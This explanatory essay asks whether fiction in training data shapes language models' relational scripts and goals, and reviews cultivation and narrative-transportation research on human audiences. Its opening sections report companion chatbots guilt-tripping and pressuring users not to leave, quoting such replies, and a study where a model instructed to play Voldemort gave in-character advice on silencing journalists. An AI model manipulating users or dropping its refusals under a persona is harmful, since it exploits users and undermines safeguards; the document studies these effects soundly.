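# Can fiction in training data shape an AI system's relational goals and scripts?

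## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Much of that text is fiction, including novels, film scripts and fan fiction. Stories repeatedly show people meeting, quarrelling, pleading and making up in familiar patterns. Many people now talk to these systems every day, some of them for company. So it matters whether the way these systems treat people comes partly from stories, and whether research on human audiences can help predict it.

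In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They used six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. A program posing as a user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was logging off. Some of the replies resembled lines from a melodrama, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Another reply narrated a grab at the user's arm. The researchers read 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used guilt, teasing hints or some other pressure to stay. In the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, none did.

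That lover is a familiar character in romances. But for novels to have caused the reply, scenes like this would have to be in the training text, which is easy to believe. Training on them would also have to change the reply, so that an otherwise identical model trained without those scenes would let the user go more easily. And the change would have to last through everything the company did to the model afterwards.

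The audit does not rule out other causes. Most of these companies earn more when users stay longer, and they may have trained or instructed their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the model was playing a part that somebody had written for it. Models could also have learned to plead from real couples' messages, which are online too. Flourish also runs on a language model, presumably one trained on plenty of fiction, but it let every user leave, so fiction in the training data is probably not enough by itself to cause the behavior. It is harder to determine whether fiction contributes at all.

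### Scripts and goals

The idea of a script came into artificial intelligence in the 1970s. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used it to account for what people know about everyday situations, and built it into SAM, a program for understanding text. The standard example is the restaurant, which Schank set out scene by scene in *Using Knowledge to Understand*: the customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A reader told only that John ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless will infer that he sat down and that somebody brought the food. A script can branch (the customer may pay the waitress or the cashier), but some steps define it, and in a restaurant those are eating and paying. Schank thought that people acquire scripts by repetition, so someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one.

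A relational script is likewise an expected sequence of moves in a relationship, such as meeting, obstacle, declaration and commitment. In *Sexual Scripts*, the sociologists Simon and Gagnon (1986) separated three levels of script. Cultural scenarios are the instructions a society shares about who does what. Interpersonal scripts are how a person applies those instructions with a particular partner, and intrapsychic scripts order the person's private wishes. They warned that cultural scenarios rarely predict behaviour completely, because the scenarios are too general to fit every case and people improvise. A collection of romances is close to a stock of cultural scenarios, and a chatbot's answer to one user's goodbye belongs to the interpersonal level, so the romances will rarely predict that answer completely.

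A relational goal is an outcome that a system tends to pursue in dealing with a person, such as continued contact, approval, exclusivity or the person's own good. Goals are harder to see than scripts, because different goals can produce the same sentence. The psychology paper *Interdependent = Compassionate?* (Niiya and Crocker, 2019) distinguishes compassionate goals, which centre on other people's needs, from self-image goals, such as appearing warm and kind. Either kind of goal could lead a system to say "I'm here if you need me."

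### Knowing, voicing, enacting, pursuing

A model could take four different things from a love story, and each needs its own test.

| | What the model has taken from fiction | One-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The usual sequence of moves | Give it half a love story and ask what happens next. |
| Voicing | The ability to speak a part on request | Ask it to play an abandoned lover and see whether the part convinces. |
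| Enacting | The moves as its own default conduct | Say goodbye in an ordinary chat, with no role assigned, and read the reply. |
| Pursuing | The aim that the moves serve | Block the usual move and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome. |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Many people, for example, know how flirting goes but never flirt. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021) quotes the psychologist Robert Abelson's three conditions for scripted behaviour. The person must have a stable mental representation of the script, the situation must evoke it, and the person must then "enter the script". Abelson placed the gap between cognition and behaviour at this third condition. Paul Wright's acquisition, activation, application model in media research is similar, and *From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent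 Practices* applies it to sexual scripts. Viewers may acquire a script from the screen and still suppress it when it conflicts with their morals.

Researchers have directly measured the gap between voicing and behaviour in language models. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used four methods, ranging from examples in the prompt to further training, to get GPT-4.1 to speak as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader might silence critical journalists, the version given examples in the prompt refused, as an assistant normally would. The version simply instructed to be Voldemort gave advice in character. A convincing voice is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave. However, the behaviour score in *Personascope* mostly measures drift towards harm, so a model that had only become needy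 would barely register on it.

A test for enacting has to observe the model outside of stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is a good template. It trains models on short stories about human characters with an odd habit, then checks whether the models show that habit in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

Pursuing is the hardest of the four to establish, and Schank's distinction between a script and a plan helps. He imagined a hungry bear. In its home forest, the bear follows a script: it goes to the usual nest and takes the honey. In a strange forest, it knows only what it likes to eat and needs a plan to find some. A chatbot that begs at every goodbye may have only a script. If begging fails and it then brings up a secret it has been meaning to share, the case for a goal gets stronger. In their farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues sorted the pressure into six tactics that all tend towards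 the same result, which looks suggestive. But they recorded only one reply per conversation, across many characters and several apps, so six chatbots with one habit each would produce the same list.

### How a chat model is made, and where fiction gets in

Developers train a chat model in stages, each starting from the model that the last one produced. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a recent family of open models, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to lower the following loss:

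L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over all T tokens of a text, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a novel reads "Please don't leave". If the model gave "leave" a probability of 0.2 after "Please don't", the loss on that token is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Over thousands of parting scenes, a model lowers its loss by getting better at predicting how such scenes go.

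The formula therefore directly favours knowing. It equally rewards correct predictions of the lover who begs and the friend who says good riddance, and it doesn't select one character for the model to be. If pretraining on fiction also produces enacting or pursuing, it must do so indirectly.

The next stage is midtraining, which is more text prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Developers can include selected novels at this stage, or stories that another model has written to show some behaviour. Outsiders often cannot tell whether they have done so. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that frontier models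 now include a midtraining stage but that developers have published little about how they build it.

Fine-tuning then continues training on a small set of examples, usually conversations. The loss is the same but covers only the assistant's turns, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) specifies for the open model OLMo 2. These examples can include fiction. In *Story Imprinting*, the user asks for a story and the assistant's turn is the story, so every word of it counts towards the loss. The model is thus trained to produce the story in the same role in which it will later answer users.

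The last stages of post-training drop the fixed target text. The model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In its common form the method maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over many of them. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference version, usually the one that entered the stage, and λ sets the price of moving. That penalty is one reason why habits from earlier training might persist.

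A program can check arithmetic and computer code, but it can't check whether a goodbye was kind. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe with eight post-training stages, leaves such open-ended qualities to the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences. Role-play and creative writing can enter this stage as prompts. The raters' taste for a touching farewell can also enter, less visibly, and some of that taste may come from films. These stages produce the Assistant, the default persona of a chat model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the Assistant to a character in a story that the model generates.

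### How researchers measure influence on people

Media researchers often start by finding out what the fiction contains. In *From Love at First Sight to Soul Mate*, Hefner and Wilson (2013) had coders log each line in 52 popular romantic comedies that expressed an idealised or more practical view of love. They then asked 335 students how often they had seen such films and how far they agreed with statements like "There will be only one real love for me".

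Researchers usually summarize a survey like this with the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation between viewing and belief. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an r of 0.1 corresponds to one percent. To adjust for other influences, such as age or sex, researchers use regression and report β. A β of 0.1 means that, among people who are alike on the other measured factors, those one standard deviation higher in viewing tend to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher in belief.

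Neither number shows that the films had any effect. Young people who already believe in soul mates may watch more of the films, and β adjusts only for measured influences.

An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random. De Freitas and colleagues did this for the farewells, with 1,161 adults who each chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain, friendly farewell and 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you." To compare results across studies, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the typical spread within the groups, which gives d. Here, d is 26 seconds divided by about 68, or 0.38. When the outcome is a percentage, as it often is in tests of models, a similar measure called h converts each proportion p to 2 × arcsin(√p) and takes the difference.

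Experiments can usually establish cause, but they are short, because researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to ten years of romances. Surveys capture that long exposure without establishing cause.

A meta-analysis combines many studies by converting each result to a common effect size, r, and taking a weighted average, Σ(w × r) / Σw. More precise studies, usually the larger ones, get more weight, w. With enough studies, a meta-analysis can also compare conditions, for instance to see whether effects are larger for films than for television. Averaging fifty surveys makes the estimated correlation more precise, but it doesn't provide better evidence of causation. If studies that found no effect went unpublished and were left out, the average will be too high.

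### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that findings about human audiences predict the direction and size of fiction's effects on models, and the conditions under which they occur. Most of the predictions come from two theories. According to cultivation theory, long exposure to recurring patterns in the media moves people's beliefs about the world towards those patterns. According to work on narrative transportation, people adopt the beliefs in a story more easily when it absorbs their attention, imagery and feelings.

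The direction of the effect is the easiest part to check. More training on stories in which love conquers all should push a model towards that view of love, or towards conduct that fits it. The test can be cleaner than with people, who choose their own stories, because a researcher can train two copies of a model on data that differs only in its stories. Comparisons between people and models still have to keep beliefs separate from conduct. Surveys of viewers mostly record beliefs, and the closest equivalent in a model is its answers to questions about relationships. A finding about belief in soul mates doesn't predict that a model will cling when a user says goodbye, unless something connects the two.

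Under the hypothesis, conditions that strengthen fiction's effect on people should also strengthen its effect on models. The amount of exposure is easy to measure in models by counting tokens or stories. Absorption is harder to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is absorbed in anything.

Effect sizes are the least reliable part of the comparison between people and models. In studies of people, d measures a shift relative to how much people differ from one another. For a model, the spread comes from repeated replies or repeated training runs, so a d of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean what it would for a group of students. It is safer to compare rankings by checking whether the kinds of story that shift people most also shift models most.

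## Repeated exposure to romantic fiction and what viewers come to believe

Research on long exposure to fiction began with television. In the late 1960s, the communication researcher George Gerbner set out to study how people picture the world in a society where nearly everyone watches television every day. Most earlier studies had tested whether a single message or genre could change an audience. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, Gerbner looked at television as a whole because he expected its recurring patterns to reach viewers whatever they watched. He called the gradual effect of these patterns cultivation.

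### How cultivation is supposed to work

The method starts with coders watching a large sample of programmes and counting what recurs, such as violent acts. Researchers then compare the counts with real statistics. Violence was far more common on American television than in American life. Researchers use the counts to define a "television answer" to each survey question, the answer a person would give if the world were like television.

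Researchers then asked comparable groups of light and heavy viewers the questions. Gerbner's measure, the cultivation differential, is the difference between the percentages of heavy and light viewers who give the television answer. On one question, according to the textbook site A First Look, heavy viewers thought 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did.

*Does Television Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations About Marriage?* (Segrin and Nabi, 2002) summarises two kinds of difference that Gerbner's group found in heavy viewers. These viewers overestimated the amount of serious crime, which is a factual error. They were also more likely to see the world as a mean place where people can't be trusted, which is an attitude that crime statistics can't prove or disprove.

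Studies of romance mostly measure students' attitudes and expectations about love, rather than their factual beliefs. Researchers could test factual beliefs by, for instance, asking students to guess what share of women's first marriages last 20 years (52% in the American figures that Hefner and Wilson cite).

*Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) describes cultivation as a two-step process. Viewers store what they see, often without meaning to, and later retrieve some of it when they need to make a judgement. L. J. Shrum studies the retrieval step. Suppose a survey asks how many people work for the police. Hardly anyone knows, so the respondent tries to think of police officers and judges how many there are by how easily examples come to mind. A person who watches crime dramas every night can think of officers easily and so gives a higher number.

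People are especially likely to take this shortcut in a survey, where they have little at stake and may want to finish quickly. Part of the cultivation differential may therefore come from hurried answers rather than settled convictions. Viewers also usually know the difference between television and the real world, so what they learn about television has to carry over to the real world before it changes a belief. Shrum's account best explains how people estimate frequency. It is harder to see how it would explain a belief in soul mates, which doesn't depend on estimating how often something happens.

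According to Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, people learn behavior by watching others, and are more likely to imitate behavior they see rewarded than behavior they see punished. So a researcher studying what viewers learn from a film should record both how often characters declare undying love and what happens to them when they do.

### What romantic comedies reward

Hefner and Wilson studied the 52 highest-grossing romantic comedies of 1998 to 2008. Six student coders, who had trained for 22 weeks, logged 375 idealistic statements in just over 93 hours of film. Of these statements, 38% were about soul mates, 30% praised a partner as perfect, 25% expressed the idea that love conquers all, and 7% were about love at first sight.

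The coders also logged 739 statements that challenged an ideal, such as a remark that marriage had ruined a perfect relationship. By this count, romantic comedies contain about twice as much doubt as idealism. But when the coders judged the overall message of each film, 39 of the 52 came out as idealistic, and in 32 of those the message was that love conquers all. Much of the doubt is there for the plot to overcome. (The coders agreed less well on these overall messages than on individual lines, so the figure of 39 is somewhat softer than the others.)

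This makes it unclear what cultivation theory predicts. Romantic comedies should make viewers more practical about love if viewers absorb the lines they hear most often, but more idealistic if they absorb how the stories turn out. Crime drama has the same ambiguity. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann, whom Bilandzic and Rössler cite, pointed out that crime shows are full of violence but usually end with the law winning, so they might make viewers feel safer.

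Characters in the films tend to reward statements of romantic ideals and punish challenges to them. In *Sex and the City*, a man tells a woman that she is the one, and she smiles, hugs him and kisses him. In *The Wedding Planner*, a man tells a woman that they have both changed since college, and she stares at him angrily and then cries. Across the 52 films, characters rewarded 56% of the idealistic statements and punished 20%, while they rewarded 27% of the challenges and punished 49%.

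Because challenges were much more common than ideals, those percentages don't show how often viewers saw each outcome. The films contained nearly equal numbers of rewarded ideals (211) and rewarded challenges (198), but far more punished challenges (361) than punished ideals (75). If people learn from these films in the way Bandura described, they may be learning to keep their doubts to themselves more than to declare their love.

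Male characters voiced nearly twice as many ideals as female characters (245 to 130). *Hookups lead to breakups for female characters in top teen romance dramas* (Dolan, 2024) also describes a gender difference, in 41 high-grossing teen dramas released between 1961 and 2019. Casual sex often came before a break-up in these films, especially when it involved a female character. Viewers who learn from consequences could therefore draw different lessons about casual sex, depending on which character they identify with.

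### What the viewers believe

Hefner and Wilson surveyed 335 students about their viewing of 20 popular romantic comedies and measured their romantic beliefs on a 15-item scale. After adjusting for sex, age, race, relationship status, parents' marriage and total film viewing, they found no reliable link between watching romantic comedies and overall romantic belief (β = 0.06), but they did find a small link with one part of the scale, the tendency to idealise a partner (β = 0.14).

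Neither result is very firm. The survey had only a 43% chance of detecting a small effect, so it could easily have missed one. The link with idealising a partner may be due to chance. If there were no real link, one at least that strong would still appear about one time in 24, and the researchers ran four of these tests, which made a chance finding more likely.

The details also fit cultivation theory badly. The theory predicts that viewers will pick up the themes that films repeat most, but viewing was barely linked to belief in soul mates (β = 0.03), the most common idealistic statement in the films, or to the belief that love conquers all (β = 0.04), the message of most of them. When Hefner and Wilson gave more weight to films with more idealistic lines, the results hardly changed.

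Students' reasons for watching predicted their beliefs better. Those who said they watched romantic comedies to learn about themselves or about what might happen to them held stronger romantic beliefs (β = 0.16), regardless of how many of the films they had seen. Hefner and Wilson count this as partial support for the idea that people learn from the films. But wanting to learn did not strengthen the link between viewing and belief, which it should have done if these students were getting more out of each film. Students who were already romantics may have been more likely to think the films could teach them about love.

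Segrin and Nabi found a clearer pattern for television. They surveyed 285 never-married students about how regularly they watched romantic comedies, soap operas, daytime talk shows and reality shows about relationships. They combined these answers into one measure of romantic viewing and recorded total television hours separately.

Romantic viewing was most strongly associated with fantasising about marriage (β = 0.39), followed by higher expectations of intimacy, such as the belief that partners should know each other's innermost feelings (β = 0.23), and a passionate style of love in which attraction is immediate and the partner is physically ideal (β = 0.15). Total viewing had slight negative associations with all three, but only the one with expectations of intimacy (β = −0.13) was statistically significant.

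The largest of these figures deserves the most caution. One of the questions on fantasising was whether students had put a lot of thought into the kind of wedding they wanted. Somebody planning a wedding has an obvious reason to watch *A Wedding Story*, which Segrin and Nabi gave as an example of a relationship show, so the interest may well have come before the viewing.

Segrin and Nabi used a less direct measure that avoids some of this problem. Before any other question, they asked students to imagine being married and to describe the marriage to a close friend. Coders then looked for 13 idealistic themes, such as resolving every argument or telling each other everything. Students who watched more romantic television included more of the themes (r = 0.19), even after the researchers controlled for the length of the descriptions. Total viewing was almost unrelated to the number of themes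 (r = 0.03). The students used their own words instead of responding to a list of romantic statements, but their existing tastes could still explain both their descriptions and their viewing.

Students who thought television was realistic had lower expectations of intimacy (β = −0.14) and were less drawn to passionate love (β = −0.15). If people learn most from what they take to be true, both associations should be positive. But the scale asked about television in general, so these students may have been thinking of quarrelling couples on talk shows. In Hefner and Wilson's survey, perceived realism made no difference to the link between watching romantic comedies and holding romantic beliefs.

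### Total viewing or genre

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to measure total viewing or viewing of particular genres. According to Bilandzic and Rössler, Gerbner defended total viewing for two reasons. First, he argued that companies make programmes for a mass audience, so the same images and values appear in all of them. Second, people watch when they have time, without choosing much, so a regular viewer can't miss the main patterns. If both claims are true, asking which genres people watch adds nothing.

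The media researcher W. James Potter argued that both assumptions are wrong. The crime rates and characters' jobs shown on screen vary by genre, and viewers prefer some genres to others. In his view, a person who watches a lot of romance should learn about romance, and total viewing hours are only a rough proxy for time spent watching a particular genre.

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples across five decades of cultivation research. The average effect was small (0.107) and varied little with most of the conditions examined. Total viewing had a stronger effect than genre viewing, which supports Gerbner's emphasis on overall exposure. An earlier meta-analysis of 20 years of research found an average effect of 0.09 and no condition that reliably changed its size.

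Research on crime shows suggests that total viewing can predict beliefs better than viewing of a particular genre. Bilandzic and Rössler reviewed nine studies of crime drama, and in seven of them, people who watched more crime drama did not hold stronger crime-related beliefs. In an early study by Gerbner's own group, total viewing was reliably associated with fear of walking alone at night, but watching crime shows was not. Among Australian children, total viewing predicted the belief that society is violent better than watching crime and adventure shows did, and watching game shows and cartoons predicted it as well as watching crime shows. That last result is hard to explain by what children learn from any one genre.

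The β values in Segrin and Nabi's study of romance on television go against the pooled result, but those in Hefner and Wilson's survey of film viewers agree with it.

| Belief or expectation | Romantic genre | All viewing |
|---|---|---|
| **Television, 285 students** | | |
| Expectations of intimacy | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Fantasising about marriage | 0.39 | −0.07 |
| Passionate love style | 0.15 | −0.01 |
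| **Films, 335 students** | | |
| Romantic belief overall | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Idealising a partner | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Students who watched more films of every kind were more romantic, though watching romantic comedies accounted for little of the difference. Hefner and Wilson suggest that films of all types contain the same romantic ideals. *Avatar*, a science-fiction adventure, has a love story, and an earlier content analysis found that about 80% of the romances in Disney films begin with love at first sight. Gerbner's assumption that content is uniform may therefore be roughly right for how films portray love.

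Total viewing time is probably the wrong measure of exposure to romance on television, because different genres are associated with different beliefs. The University of Michigan's *Isn't it romantic?* describes a survey of 625 students by Julia Lippman, L. Monique Ward and Rita Seabrook, who asked about romantic films, marriage-themed reality shows and sitcoms separately. Students who watched more romantic films believed more strongly that love finds a way, and those who watched more of the reality shows believed more strongly in love at first sight and true love. But students who often watched sitcoms whose characters dated several people had weaker beliefs in soul mates and in a nearly perfect love. Adding up the hours for all three would partly cancel out these opposite associations.

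An older study of high school seniors by Nancy Signorielli, which Segrin and Nabi discuss, also suggests that television as a whole gives a mixed picture of marriage. Seniors who watched more television were slightly more doubtful about marriage as a way of life, but also slightly more likely to expect to marry and stay married.

The disagreement therefore seems to come partly from the topics studied. Hermann and colleagues averaged results across many topics, and cultivation researchers have studied violence most. Total viewing should predict beliefs well where most programmes tell much the same story, but genre should matter more where programmes contradict each other. In a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 12,016 participants, media use had a correlation of 0.09 with accepting rape myths, which are false beliefs that blame victims or excuse attackers. Pornography, especially violent pornography,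 accounted for most of the link, which also suggests that genre matters.

None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and one result does not fit it well. If content is what matters, giving more weight to the more idealistic films should have strengthened Hefner and Wilson's results, but it didn't. Romantic comedies may be too alike for the weighting to matter. Hermann and colleagues also found that the advantage of total viewing has shrunk over time. This would be expected if people now choose more of what they watch, as streaming allows, because Gerbner's second assumption depended on viewers not choosing.

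### Romance studies since 2024

Hallmark, an American television channel, is close to an ideal case for studying cultivation, the idea that repeated exposure to media shapes viewers' beliefs. Its romances follow one formula, and it has often released as many as 40 holiday films in a year. The University of Mississippi's *Romance Media Could Alter Perceptions of Relationships, Study Says* (2024) reports that people who watch more Hallmark films are more likely to believe in soul mates and love at first sight, that relationships are either meant to be or not, and that men and women can't be just friends. Carrie Smith, the psychologist who led the research, warned that people who already hold these beliefs may be drawn to the films.

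*Reading Romance Fiction* (Shoemaker, 2026) summarises Hallmark research by Rios and colleagues, in which romantic media remained linked to belief in destiny after the researchers adjusted for daily television viewing. Belief that relationships grow through effort was unrelated to romantic media but stronger among people who watched more television in general. Here again, the romantic genre and television as a whole were associated with different ideas of love.

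Shoemaker studied romance novels, surveying two samples of undergraduate women, with 601 in the second, and registering her plans in advance. She asked whether they saw sexual compatibility as something a couple either has or lacks from the start (sexual destiny) or as something they can build (sexual growth). Based on the film and television studies, she predicted that romance readers would lean towards destiny, but her results did not match that prediction.

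Reading romance was not associated with stronger belief in destiny in either sample. Women who had been reading it for more years believed slightly more in growth, with a correlation of 0.10 in the first sample and 0.18 in the second. Finding the link with growth twice makes it more credible than a single result of the same size. The link also involved years of reading, the kind of exposure that cultivation theory is about.

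But the result depends on how exposure is measured. Shoemaker also gave the first sample a list of 50 romance authors mixed with 20 invented or irrelevant names and asked which they recognised. This test estimates exposure without relying on people's memory of their habits, and scores were unrelated to any of the beliefs. A romance novel is long enough to show a couple working at their relationship in detail, which could explain the earlier result, but testing that explanation would require counting such scenes, as Hefner and Wilson did for films.

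Women in the second sample who thought the sex scenes in romance novels were more realistic tended to believe more in destiny (r = 0.22). Segrin and Nabi found a correlation in the opposite direction for perceived realism. The results may differ because Shoemaker asked about a specific kind of scene, whereas Segrin and Nabi asked about all of television.

Two large recent surveys come from China, where micro-dramas, serials made for phones with episodes a few minutes long, have become a popular form of romance. Hua, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 students for *Sustainable intimate relationship beliefs in digital romantic media contexts*. Students who watched more micro-dramas were more inclined to judge partners by wealth and looks (r = 0.33) and more tolerant of controlling behaviour (r = 0.26), but their belief in equality between partners was hardly different (r = −0.05). Micro-dramas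 may well contain rich suitors and possessive ones but no particular argument against equality, so this pattern is roughly what one would expect if viewers were picking up specific scripts.

The first two correlations are two or three times the pooled average for television. Micro-dramas may be unusually influential, but the correlations may also be high because the researchers wrote several of the measures for this study and students reported their viewing and beliefs in the same questionnaire.

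Hua and colleagues also measured how far students had accepted what they call unsustainable romantic scripts, in which money proves love or possessiveness counts as devotion. Acceptance correlated much more strongly with the students' beliefs than viewing did (r = −0.62 with the overall score for healthy beliefs, against −0.30 for viewing). The researchers conclude that exposure matters less than whether a viewer accepts the script. That conclusion has some merit, but accepting a script in which control is a sign of love is nearly the same as tolerating control in a relationship, so a high correlation between them was to be expected.

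Being absorbed in the dramas was also associated with less healthy beliefs (r = −0.39), more strongly than the amount of viewing was. *Micro-Drama narrative engagement and marriage anxiety among Chinese college and university students* (Hua, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion survey of 2,015 students that measured engagement, including immersion in the story and identification with its characters, but not the amount of viewing. More engaged students were much more likely to compare real partners and relationships with those on the screen (β = 0.61). Those who did put more weight on a partner's money and family background (β = 0.36) and were more anxious about marriage (β = 0.28).

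## How a single absorbing story changes beliefs

Surveys can link absorption in romantic dramas to beliefs about love, but they can't show that the absorption changed those beliefs. Experiments with a single story come closer to showing this. Researchers have people read or watch the story, measure how absorbed they became, and then ask about beliefs the story implies.

Most of these experiments build on the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of readers to travellers, who go some distance from home, lose touch with parts of it and come back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, made this idea measurable. They defined transportation as a state in which attention, imagery and feelings all focus on the events of a story.

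Green and Brock gave several reasons why people in this state should be easier to persuade. Readers caught up in a plot are less able and less inclined to raise objections. This matters if, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed, people believe what they read by default and need effort to reject it. Vivid images can also make the events resemble personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. And readers grow fond of the characters, so they may give more weight to what those characters believe or suffer.

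In the leading theories of persuasion, people change their minds lastingly when they weigh arguments against what they already know. Absorption in a story works differently. Someone who reads a leaflet claiming that long-distance relationships can last may think of several that didn't, while someone reading a novel about such a couple mostly wants to know whether they will stay together.

Researchers now think that transported readers stay partly aware of the real world. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes a state that comes and goes, with attention sharpest at suspenseful moments. In one study it reviews, the most absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories bring back memories that fit them, and those memories can reinforce the message. When a story contradicts readers' own experience, they may turn critical and stop being absorbed.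 A love story should therefore strengthen a belief that a reader's life already supports more easily than it overturns one.

### Transportation and identification

Transportation is involvement in a whole story, while identification is a bond with one character. Readers who identify with a character lose some awareness of themselves and temporarily take on that character's perspective and goals. Transportation and identification often occur together, but Green and Appel treat them as distinct and cite several studies in which identification helped change attitudes.

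The difference matters for stories about relationships. Two readers may be equally absorbed in a break-up scene, but one may share the feelings of the person who leaves and the other the feelings of the person left behind. They could take opposite lessons from the scene, and a measure of absorption alone would not predict which lesson each reader takes.

Identification also differs from wanting to be like a character, as a child may want to be like a superhero, and from feeling that a character is a friend. Green and Brock measured only how favourably readers rated the characters. Transported readers rated them more favourably, but liking the characters seemed to explain the link between transportation and belief for only one of the four beliefs in their main experiments.

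### A murder at the mall

For their first three experiments, Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from a bestseller about how people die. In the story, a college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the girl to death.

After reading, students rated 15 statements from 1 to 7, which gave a transportation score between 15 and 105. Some statements were about attention, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", which counted against transportation. Others were about feelings or mental pictures of the characters. As a check, the researchers rewrote the story so that a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie the giggles and nobody dies. The average score fell from 74 to 62.

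The story implied certain beliefs without arguing for them. Green and Brock asked readers how common stabbings are, whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, whether people get what they deserve, and whether crime pays. They then compared the answers of the more transported half of the readers with those of the less transported half.

In the third and largest experiment, with 274 students, the more transported readers gave answers closer to the story on all four topics. The differences were about d = 0.3 for the frequency of violence and for the injustice of the world, 0.36 for the belief that crime doesn't pay, and 0.16 for restrictions on patients. The difference on patient restrictions was not statistically reliable in that experiment, but it was when the researchers combined all three experiments. The measure of injustice was weak, since answers to its two questions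 were only loosely related.

Green and Brock also tested whether transported readers objected less. In the second experiment, they asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle anything that rang false, a task they named after Pinocchio. The more transported half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less transported half circled between 10 and 11. This fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but it could also be that readers who keep noticing things that ring false have trouble becoming absorbed.

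### Labelling a story as fact or fiction

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, another group read that it was a doctor's dream. The label had no reliable effect on how transported the students were, or on their beliefs in any full sample.

Many students, however, got the label wrong afterwards, including 91 in the third experiment, about a third of the sample. The most common mistake among those who had read the "fiction" was to report that the events were true. They may have thought the question asked for their own opinion, or the vivid details may have resembled memories of real events. Among students who remembered the label correctly, there were a few differences. In the second experiment, those who believed the story was true moved closer to the story on two of the four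 topics. In the first experiment, the only difference was in the opposite direction.

The fourth experiment was a better test of whether labelling a story as fact or fiction matters. Students had to mark which it was before reading, and nearly all of them still remembered afterwards. The label again made no difference. This time the story was "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, each refuse to kill the other, and the beliefs concerned loyalty and friendship, such as whether people should lay down their lives for a best friend. A reader can accept such a belief whether or not the boy existed, so the result may not extend to factual claims. Beliefs about how to treat a partner are mostly like these beliefs about loyalty.

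### Picking up false facts

Fiction also contains incidental claims about the world, and readers absorb some of the false ones. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes an early experiment by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice. Participants read "The Kidnapping", about a student whose abduction turns out to be a prank. The characters make both true and false claims about real-world topics, such as whether mental illness is contagious or whether brushing is good for teeth. When the story had given the false version of a claim, participants later took longer to judge whether the claim was true. Later experiments with similar stories found that readers also agreed more with the false claims.

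Appel and Richter studied how long this lasts. They gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims or an unrelated story, and tested some immediately and others two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect immediately and a larger one after two weeks. Readers were less certain of their beliefs right after the story, but their certainty was back to normal two weeks later. They seemed to have come to treat the claims as general knowledge.

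Psychologists call such growth a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because of its source, then forget the source faster than the content. Research by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues supports the idea that people forget the source. Shortly after reading a story, readers could usually tell which facts came from it, but they were worse at this after a week or so.

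The explanation fits poorly with Green and Brock's results, though. If readers discount fiction at first, labeling a story as fiction should weaken its effect right after reading, and it mostly didn't. Readers may be more careful with factual claims, such as those about teeth, than with moral lessons, such as those about loyalty. The growth in the effect over time also needs more support, because dividing 81 people by story and by delay left small groups.

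### What the pooled experiments found

Meta-analyses of these experiments measure different things, and their averages are easy to confuse. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled studies of whether exposure to a story moves people towards its message. They found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. An r of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. The figure for behaviour comes from only five studies, so it doesn't establish that stories affect behaviour more than beliefs, attitudes or intentions.

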